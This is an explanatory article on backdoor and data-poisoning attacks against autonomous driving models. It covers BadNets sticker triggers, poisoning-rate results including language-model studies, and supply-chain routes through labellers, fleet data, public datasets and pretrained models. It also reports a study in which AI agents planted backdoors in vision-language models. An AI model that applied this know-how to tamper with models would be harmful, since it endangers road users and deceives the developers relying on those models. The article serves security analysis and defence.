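# Backdoors in autonomous driving models and the plausibility of trigger-based attacks

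## What a backdoor in a driving model is

Self-driving cars rely on models trained on recorded data to recognise things like lanes, cyclists and stop signs. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in such a model and that stays dormant until a chosen cue, the trigger, appears. It is sometimes called a trojan.

A driving model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small yellow sticker on a stop sign. A car running such a model might stop at every ordinary stop sign, even in rain, at dusk or when branches partly cover the sign, but mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit and drive on. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a sign classifier with this flaw. A manufacturer could test the car for months without finding the flaw if no sign on the test route carried the sticker.

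### How driving software is built

An autonomous car's cameras record images, its lidar measures distances with laser light, and its radar uses radio waves to track the position and speed of objects. In the older, modular design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a chain of separate programs processes these measurements. Localisation finds the car's position on a map. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their speed. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. At an ordinary stop sign, perception outputs the label "stop", planning produces a path that ends at the line, and control applies the brakes.

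Some parts of this chain rely on learning from data more than others. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) rates AI's role as predominant in localisation, perception and planning, and somewhat smaller in control. Perception is the obvious place for a backdoor because it relies heavily on AI and an attacker can put things in front of the camera.

Control can also be vulnerable to backdoors, though less obviously. A common type of controller uses the present error (for example, the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead), the sum of past errors, and the rate at which the error is changing. It multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues) points out that engineers often derive those fixed numbers from recorded drives, so someone who alters the recordings can change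 the numbers.

The newer design is the end-to-end model, a single learned model that maps sensor data to a path or to driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Wayve and Waabi take the same approach. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and applies it to systems whose learned parts share a training objective built around the final driving behaviour, whether or not those parts remain distinct.

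Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, trains its driving model end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, but the model still has recognisable components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. A separate layer outside the model checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This layer is also AI-based, so it is not a purely hand-written safeguard.

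The system's design determines where a backdoor's effect becomes visible. In a modular system, one program passes the wrong label, "speed limit", to the next, and engineers can log it and investigate why it appeared. A pure end-to-end model may never produce a label, so when the sticker changes the path, an investigator has only the path to examine.

### Training, and how researchers measure a backdoor

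A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers collect examples, each labeled with the correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the labels. In symbols, the algorithm looks for weights *w* that minimize the sum of *L*(*F*(*x*; *w*), *z*) over all examples, where *x* is an image, *z* is its label, *F*(*x*; *w*) is the network's answer, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing stop signs, and whatever rule the network learns is spread across the weights, so a person cannot simply read it.

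End-to-end driving models need a different sort of label. In the first training stage that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the model learns to predict what a human driver did with the wheel and pedals, so the recorded driving is the label. In the second, developers refine the model with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins, partly in simulation. An attacker could therefore tamper with recorded manoeuvres or rewards, as well as with labels on pictures.

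To find out whether training worked, developers keep some examples back. This validation set plays no part in adjusting the weights, and the network's accuracy on it indicates how the network will do on new images. Gu and colleagues build their formal definition of a backdoor around this check. A customer orders a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on the validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker wants to deliver weights that satisfy two conditions:

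- accuracy on the customer's validation set meets the threshold, although the attacker has never seen that set
- on any input that carries the trigger, the model gives an answer different from the one an honestly trained model would give.

These conditions conflict little, because the validation set measures behaviour on ordinary signs and the backdoor changes behaviour on signs with the sticker. Unless the test images happen to include the sticker, the customer can't tell from a perfect validation score how the model will behave when it appears.

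In data poisoning, an attacker alters training examples or their labels. Research often reports the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images of signs, of which 2,000 are stop signs, and an attacker alters 500 of the stop signs. The poisoning rate is 1%, but it would be 25% if counted over stop signs alone, so it matters which total a paper uses.

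The finished model correctly classifies 9,800 of 10,000 ordinary signs, a *clean accuracy* of 98%. This has to be compared with the accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor. If that is also 98%, clean accuracy doesn't reveal the tampering. The researchers then put the sticker on 200 new stop signs, and the model classifies 190 of them as speed limit signs. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants, is 95%.

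The attacker's goal differs between studies, and so does the meaning of a high success rate. An attack on a sign classifier succeeds when the model mislabels a single image. Burbano and colleagues attack a controller that keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and they measure success by counting crashes. A 95% success rate against a sign classifier does not measure how often a car would hit something.

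Accuracy on clean inputs also distinguishes a backdoor from cruder sabotage. An attacker can poison data just to make a model worse, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider such a model unlikely to reach production because its poor performance would be noticeable. They consider backdoors more severe because a backdoored model performs well and the people testing it don't know what trigger to look for.

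### Backdoors, adversarial examples and conventional software backdoors

Suppose again that a car drives through the stop sign at one junction. At least three kinds of attack could cause this, and they require quite different access. A witness would see the same event whatever the cause, and people might call any deliberate cause a "backdoor" or a "hack".

An attacker puts a backdoor in a driving model's learned weights before the car reaches the road, by altering the training data, the training code or the weights themselves. If the trigger is an object, such as a sticker on a road sign, someone later has to put it in place. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs the model meets in use. Early access lets the attacker choose the trigger, which can be a plain yellow square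 or anything else the model can learn to recognise, including something passers-by would ignore. An attacker might even choose a condition that occurs naturally, such as a certain kind of weather, so that nobody has to place anything, but testers would then be more likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

An attacker who uses an adversarial example needs no access during training. Nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker exploits a weakness it already had. At the junction, this too might be a sticker on a stop sign, but the attacker finds its pattern by searching for something that this model, or one like it, gets wrong. Published attacks on cars as sold belong in this category. The attacker must be able to change what the camera sees during the attack and must also know something about the model. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model in full, from black-box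 attackers, who know little or nothing about its workings and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the black-box case to be the usual one for cars, since manufacturers keep their models proprietary.

A conventional software backdoor is an instruction hidden in ordinary program code, such as one to ignore stop signs after a certain message arrives. The learned model is unchanged and still correctly outputs "stop", but later code discards that output. The attacker needs earlier access to the source code, the update system or the car's computer, and then a way to send the message, possibly from another country. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, whose practitioners have long dealt with them. A reviewer who reads the code may find the hidden instruction, whereas a file of weights contains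 no such line. Gu and colleagues call for tools to inspect neural networks comparable to those that programmers already have for software.

A clean copy of the model, trained on data that nobody has tampered with, would help an investigator tell these cases apart. The clean copy should still read "stop" on a sign with the yellow sticker from the backdoor attack, because it never learned to respond to that sticker. The adversarial sticker will probably fool the clean copy too. With the software backdoor, both copies read the sign correctly, and the fault lies elsewhere in the car.

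The categories overlap when an intruder uses conventional hacking to plant a backdoor in the weights, for example by breaking into a company's servers and changing its training code. NIST lists control of source code as one route to a backdoor attack. Whether the result is called a model backdoor depends on whether the planted behaviour is in the weights or in the surrounding program when the car is driving.

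### Driver assistance and robotaxis in 2026

How much harm a misread sign can do depends partly on whether a person is watching. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly (SAE, 2022). Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* describes the higher levels. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must help when the system prompts them. Level 4 does not rely on a person within set conditions, which for a robotaxi usually include a fixed service area. Level 5 would cover every road and condition that a human driver could manage.

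Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD (Supervised) to US customers in November 2026. The driver must still watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), which makes it a Level 2 system. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's approach as camera-only, though version 14 added sound from microphones. Waymo's current robotaxi operates without a safety driver. It has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. It also has external microphones to pick up sirens (Waymo, 2026).

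Some Teslas have a supervising driver and others do not, so a passenger cannot tell from the brand alone which arrangement applies. Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries the public unsupervised in Austin and Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). FSD version 15 and Tesla's robotaxi service share a vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into a form the rest of the system can use. Tampering with that encoder could therefore affect cars with or without a supervising driver.

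Extra sensors help against some triggers more than others. Lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but it maps shapes, and Waymo relies on cameras to read signs. A map may be more useful against the yellow sticker, because detailed maps can record where traffic signs stand. Waymo's software uses its map as another input alongside the sensors.

### The links an attack must complete

Burbano and colleagues divide a backdoor attack into an offline phase, in which the attacker poisons the data, and an online phase, in which the attacker activates the trigger. On a public road, the attack can fail at more points. To cause a crash, an attacker has to complete all of the following steps, roughly in this order.

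1. **Teach the model the trigger.** The model must respond reliably to the sticker while its clean accuracy stays high enough for the developer to accept it.
2. **Get the tampered model into a car.** Poisoned data or altered weights have to enter a manufacturer's development process, and the backdoor has to survive whatever retraining and compression happen before release.
3. **Make the trigger work on the road.** A moving camera sees the sticker from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, over many successive frames.
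4. **Turn the wrong output into a dangerous manoeuvre.** Other sensors, the map, a layer that checks paths or an attentive driver may each correct the mistake before anyone comes to harm.
5. **Escape detection.** This applies from the first poisoned example onwards, through the developer's tests and the car's time on the road. An attacker who hopes to use the backdoor twice must also get past the investigation of the first crash.

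## How a model learns to obey a trigger

An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data without changing the training program. The developer's own algorithm adjusts the weights to fit every example it receives, including any that pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen answer.

### The training objective with poisoned data

Write (*x*, *y*) for a clean pair, meaning an image and its correct label. Let *T*(*x*) be the same image with the trigger added, and *y*\* the answer that the attacker wants. As before, *F*(*x*; *w*) is the network's answer when its weights are *w*, and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Once the training set contains poisoned examples, the algorithm looks for weights that minimise

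Σ *L*(*F*(*x*; *w*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*F*(*T*(*x*); *w*), *y*\*)

where the left-hand sum runs over the clean pairs and the right-hand sum over the triggered pairs. In the stop sign example, *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, *y* is "stop", *T*(*x*) is the photograph with a yellow sticker on the sign, and *y*\* is "speed limit". A network that ignores the sticker incurs a penalty on every triggered pair, and the algorithm can lower the total by giving the sticker some weight.

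The sums don't conflict, because *x* and *T*(*x*) are different images and a model can give each a different answer. A toy classifier with two measurements shows that a backdoor need not change any answers on clean images. Suppose one measurement is +1 for a stop sign's red octagon and −1 for a speed limit sign's white rectangle, and the other is 1 if there is a yellow square and 0 if there isn't. The classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and answers "stop" if the total is positive and "speed limit" otherwise. With weights of 1 and −3, it correctly classifies an ordinary stop sign, which scores 1, and an ordinary speed limit sign, which scores −1. A stop sign with the yellow sticker scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The yellow-square measurement is always 0 on clean images, so its weight has no effect on those answers.

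Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version of this. If ordinary data vary in only some of the directions that a linear classifier can use, an attacker can put the trigger in an unused direction, which they describe as "learning two classifiers in one". They also define a model family's *memorization capacity* as roughly the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which it can attach arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For some of the simpler problems they analyse, a backdoor is impossible.

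Large networks usually have enough capacity to learn a trigger alongside their main task. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn to match images with captions. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million weights, had mixed results at 5 million, and succeeded consistently at 30 million. The larger models were also more accurate, so a developer who enlarges a model to improve its performance may also make it easier to backdoor.

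*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes how a backdoor forms in a single artificial neuron, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The neuron adds a squared term to an ordinary linear score. Training on clean data sets this term to zero, but poisoned examples make it nonzero and turn it into a detector for the trigger. The change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share of the training data, so it is almost zero when that share is small.

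A validation set without triggers measures only the left-hand sum. Adding more ordinary images to it makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise but provides no information about *T*(*x*).

Someone who controls the finished model can hide a backdoor even from a tester who can choose the inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) build such a backdoor from digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who sent a message. The backdoor doesn't come from poisoned data, and the attacker triggers it by computing a slightly different change for each input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. No result this strong is known for stickers. A tester who happened to try yellow squares would find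 the sticker backdoor, and some defences try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model itself.

### BadNets: stickers on traffic signs

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one, and each time the network gave the false digit for more than 99.9% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

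Gu and colleagues then attacked a traffic-sign detector, a network that finds signs in a photograph and classifies them. The training set held 8,612 images from US roads, with signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the triggers onto the training images digitally, scaled to the size of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit".

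| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest baseline) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The three networks would probably pass an acceptance test based on average accuracy, and the one with the flower trigger scored slightly above the baseline. But all three were less accurate on ordinary speed limit signs, with a drop of 12 points for the bomb trigger. A customer that required a minimum accuracy for each class might have rejected that network. Gu and colleagues report only one network for each trigger, so some of the difference may be chance.

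In another version of the attack, the yellow square made the network give any wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. A network without the backdoor scored 82.0% on signs with the square and 90.0% on signs without it. The square therefore reduces accuracy somewhat by itself, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but the poisoned training causes most of the drop.

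Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, even though the stickers in its training images were all digital. The test used only one photograph and did not involve a car.

Gu and colleagues could see part of how the networks detected the trigger. A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into shapes. In the last convolutional layer of the sign network, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. In the digit network, filters dedicated to the trigger appeared in the first layer. The researchers suggest that the sign network needed several layers to detect the trigger because signs, and the stickers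 on them, appear at many sizes and angles.

### Whether the backdoor survives retraining

Developers often train an existing model further for a new task, which is called transfer learning. To test whether a backdoor would survive this, Gu and colleagues retrained their US network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs in five categories. They kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained only the final layers, which turn visual features into a label.

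The resulting Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a Swedish network built from a US model without the backdoor. On images with the trigger, the backdoored network scored 61.6% and the other scored 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the other. The backdoor had survived in a much weaker form. The backdoored network still labeled most triggered signs correctly, and the test showed only a loss of accuracy, not a particular wrong label that the attacker could count on.

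An attacker can strengthen the backdoor's effect before releasing the model. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%. When they multiplied the weights by 100, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered images and 59.4% on clean ones. A user would be more likely to reject a model that performed so poorly on ordinary signs.

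This test favoured the backdoor's survival, because the trigger neurons were in layers that nobody retrained. By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that a few extra passes through a small set of clean data made backdoors ineffective without harming performance. In language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The speed depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training, even among backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly before the clean training.

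Neither result guarantees that retraining removes a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoor persists through further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls complete removal an unsolved problem.

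If a car manufacturer downloads a model with a backdoor, the backdoor may fade during any round of clean training that adjusts all the layers. But when the poisoned examples are in the manufacturer's own archive, even a model trained from scratch on that archive can learn the trigger again.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The attack on US signs used images of stop signs wrongly labeled "speed limit", so a person checking the data could spot the mismatch without knowing anything about triggers. A wrong label can also be something other than a category, such as a lane line drawn in the wrong place in lane detection data.

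A correct-label attack avoids this mismatch. The attacker adds the sticker only to speed limit signs and leaves their labels unchanged, so *y*\* in the formula equals the true label for every poisoned example. The model may learn to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed limit sign. The attacker later puts the sticker on a stop sign to make the model misclassify it.

Teaching a network to obey a trigger is difficult when the training images are correctly labelled, because the network can already recognise a speed limit sign by its shape and numbers with little reliance on a trigger such as a sticker. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that simply adding a trigger to such images was ineffective. The attack succeeded after the researchers altered the images to make them hard to classify without the trigger, while keeping them recognisable enough that the labels still looked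 right to a human.

Correct-label poisoning worked more easily on a simulated driver. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) used a car-racing game in which a model sees a small image of the track and chooses between accelerating, braking, steering left, steering right and doing nothing. The model learned by copying recorded drives, as end-to-end driving models do in their first training stage, although another AI system had produced these recordings. The researchers put a red square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some of the images in which the recorded driver accelerated, but changed none of the recorded actions.

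Poisoning 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to train the model to respond to the trigger. With the square present, the model accelerated about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on clean data. Its average score in normal driving was 839, against 841 for the clean model. A less conspicuous square of random-looking noise triggered acceleration 80% of the time.

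The attack may have worked without altered images because driving often allows more than one right action. On a straight stretch of track, accelerating and doing nothing can both be reasonable, so the red square gives the model information that the road does not. A stop sign has only one correct label. If this explanation is right, it is easier to poison recorded driving than pictures of signs while keeping the labels correct. However, the game is very different from real driving, and the researchers inserted the square directly into the model's input.

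### Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

Gu and colleagues' digit attack succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training data. If an attack always needed a fixed share of the data, large datasets would offer some protection, since poisoning even 1% of a 100-million-image archive would take a million images. If it needed only a fixed number of poisoned images, enlarging the archive wouldn't make the attack harder and might give the attacker more places to insert them.

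Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 of these documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

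A second set of experiments varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, using a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of the poisoning rate. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

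Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Manoj and Blum's theory supports this, because the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success in their setting does not depend on the number of clean examples.

Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern, within limits, when they poisoned collections of captioned images from the internet. 300 poisoned images worked equally well among 50,000 images and among 3 million. 75 poisoned images worked just as well until the collection reached about a million images, but were less effective at 2 and 3 million. Dilution can therefore still weaken an attack when the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum needed.

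A smaller share of poisoned data may also require a more visible trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model's internal features stay fixed during training. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Seddik and Seddik offer this as a possible explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models. It explains only part of that finding, since the required strength still grows as the share falls.

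Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

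Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples show the task without the name, and this contrast points to the name. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

strength = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

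Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q* ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task exactly. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples, because the term *c*/*n*ₚ remains. In the experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

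With enough poisoned examples, one of the models learned the behaviour without any clean data. But when the poisoned share was so low that the small training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again.

Souly and colleagues studied language models, and Clarke and colleagues mostly did too, but the latter also tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When the fine-tuning data included no clean images of those digits, the network classified other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. On new images of 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean images. If road signs behave similarly, an attacker who poisoned images of stop signs might not need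 clean data for a sticker to work on stop signs, but clean data could help the sticker work on signs whose images the attacker hadn't poisoned.

Studies closer to driving mostly report shares:

- *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. The success rate levelled off once poisoned examples exceeded 0.9% of the data.
- *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that backdoors in a vision-language model worked when 1% of the training data was poisoned and failed completely at 0.1%.
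- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) took image triggers that had performed poorly at 1% and found that they succeeded reliably at about 5%.

The failure at 0.1% could mean that driving models need a larger share of poisoned examples, or only that they need a larger number. A share of 0.1% is 5 examples in a dataset of 5,000 and 500 in a dataset of 500,000. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean data, as Souly and colleagues did.

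A huge archive probably does not protect a driving model by itself either. The results on captioned images support this, and driving archives contain the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe, with many ordinary stop signs for every one with a sticker. The figure of 250 is much less likely to carry over to driving, because Souly and colleagues used an exact string of text to trigger a simple behaviour. A sticker's appearance varies on the road, and an end-to-end model has to learn to respond with a path or a braking action.

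It is also unclear what counts as one example in driving data. A camera that records 30 frames a second for ten seconds produces 300 nearly identical images of a single sign. These may teach a model much less about the sticker than 300 photographs of different signs would.

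## How a backdoor could get into a car's software

A few hundred poisoned examples have no effect on a car unless its manufacturer installs a model trained on them. To get a backdoor into that model, an attacker has to change the training data, the computers that run the training, or the finished weights, and few people can reach all three. For example, a worker who labels pictures never handles the weights, and a mechanic who can open up a car's computer has no access to the training archive.

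Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet appeared in the wild. The precedents for these routes are therefore mostly demonstrations by researchers, or attacks that targeted AI systems for some other purpose.

### Labels, fleet recordings and public data

Developers often pay outside firms to label their data, for example by drawing boxes around cars and classifying signs. A dishonest labeller could mark a stop sign as a speed limit sign using only an ordinary account in the labelling tool. But a labeller who can't edit the images can't add a trigger, such as a sticker, so the trigger would have to be something that already appears in them. The firm's managers, or an intruder in its systems, might also be able to change the images.

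Developers can catch wrong labels by having several people label the same image, or by mixing in images whose correct labels they already know. These checks miss the correct-label attack, but developers could catch it by comparing the returned images with the ones they sent out.

Tesla stopped using an outside labelling firm, though its stated reasons were unrelated to security. In the recorded presentation *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Tesla's engineers complained that the firm was slow and its labels were disappointing. By then Tesla had more than 1,000 in-house labellers working alongside the engineers, and it kept statistics on each labeller's output.

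Even 1,000 people could not label all the data by hand, so Tesla also used an automatic system. According to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021), Ashok Elluswamy, then the director of Autopilot software, said that cars send in clips combining video with GPS and motion readings, and large neural networks on Tesla's servers label them. These networks can use later parts of a recording to determine where a pedestrian went next, which a moving car can't do. In one project the system labelled 10,000 clips within a week, a job that would have taken people several months.

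Automatic labelling gives fewer people the chance to mislabel a picture, but anyone who tampered with the labelling networks could affect far more clips than a single dishonest worker could. Tesla also combines recordings from different cars that have passed the same place (16 in one example) and makes their versions of the road agree. A doctored clip might stand out, but a real object beside the road would appear in all 16.

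Some of the clips come from customers' cars, so an owner could try to poison the data. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* limits these recordings to 30 seconds and requires the owner's consent. An owner would have to break into the car's computer to doctor the files, but could instead stage real scenes in front of the cameras. With an end-to-end model, the owner's driving would supply the label. Kalra and colleagues' attack on a simulated driver required no knowledge of the model's internals, but it used digitally edited recordings.

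Most driving never reaches the training set. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy, by then head of Tesla's AI team, explained that the fleet produces more data than the company could store. Tesla picks out useful clips with hand-written conditions, with small networks that detect particular situations, and by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. An outsider can't see these filters and would have to get many staged clips through them. But the filters favour rare events, and a staged scene might look like one.

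Tesla's privacy protections could make poisoned clips harder to remove from its training data. The company does not link fleet-learning clips to an owner or a car, so an engineer who found one poisoned clip might have no direct way to find others from the same source.

The nearest real precedent for poisoning through users comes from email. Reese and colleagues describe attempts to weaken Gmail's spam classifier by gradually shifting what it treated as unwanted mail. The attackers wanted to get their spam through and did not use a hidden trigger.

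Someone might poison a fleet's data without owning a car. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) considered a company whose cars have learned to read traffic lights in one town and then retrain in a second, using images labelled by honest people. The attacker rents electronic billboards next to some of the lights and shows a different animal for each colour. The network learns to rely partly on the animals. Once the cars are in service, the attacker swaps the pictures, so the animal that used to accompany green may appear beside a red light.

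Patel and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with 37 traffic lights in the second town. A network retrained on clean data was right 98% of the time, even with billboards in view. The swap cut accuracy to 77% when 3 of the lights had billboards during training, 62% when 18 did, and 34% when all 37 did. The effect also carried over to lights that had no billboard during training. In that version, accuracy fell to 85% with 3 poisoned lights and 63% with 18.

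A real attacker would need to keep each billboard changing in time with its traffic light for as long as the cars were collecting data. The simulated company also retrained its model on data from a single small town. In recordings from a whole country, the few lights paired with billboards would be a tiny share of the total, although the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share. Still, every label was correct and nobody tampered with the files, so auditing the labels and checking the files would not have exposed the attack.

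Public datasets are open to more people, including anyone who contributes to one or hosts part of it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also mentions intercepting data on its way from the car to storage. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Parts of a large dataset may be hosted on many websites, and when one of the domain names expires, a stranger can buy it and replace the files. Developers who still trust the address then download the replacements.

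A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets a developer detect whether someone swapped the file after the publisher computed the checksum. It can't detect poisoning that happened before then.

Enlarging a public dataset can also multiply the poisoned examples in it. Developers often enlarge datasets by generating altered copies of existing examples. This step, known as augmentation, tends to make poisoning less likely to succeed. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) tested its effect on poisoned public driving data of the kind that lidar produces, using a neural network to generate the new examples. The poison survived, and augmentation could even increase the number of poisoned examples. Classifiers that used the enlarged datasets made worse decisions as a result.

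### Pretrained models from third parties

A developer who starts from someone else's model inherits any backdoor in its weights. An attacker can therefore publish a tampered copy of a popular model for others to download. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers put a tampered language model online under a name that resembled a trusted publisher's. Criminals have uploaded model files that run malicious code, but that conventional attack needs no backdoor in the weights.

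Downloading only from the original publisher and verifying the checksum protect against lookalike copies of a model. Neither step helps if the publisher is dishonest or has used a tampered model. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem but costs much more.

Until recently, tampering with a model took some skill in machine learning. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) assigned the task to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents planted backdoors in five small open vision-language models, and each successful run cost about $10 to $29. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one other run.

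Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content. With the trigger present, they approved 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. The other two read text in documents, and the trigger made them give the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most about two percentage points.

None of the five models was built for driving. The trigger was a digital change to the image, too faint for a person to notice, and a car's camera might not pick up such a small change on a real road. Compression, which developers use to fit a model onto a smaller computer, left some of the backdoors working. In other cases it removed the backdoor but also ruined the model's ordinary answers, which a developer would notice.

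The low cost of building a backdoor matters most for people who already have access to a company's weights. Dabholkar and colleagues point out that an insider or an intruder could tamper directly with a model in use. Such a person once had to know how to build a backdoor or recruit someone who did.

### Insiders and training servers

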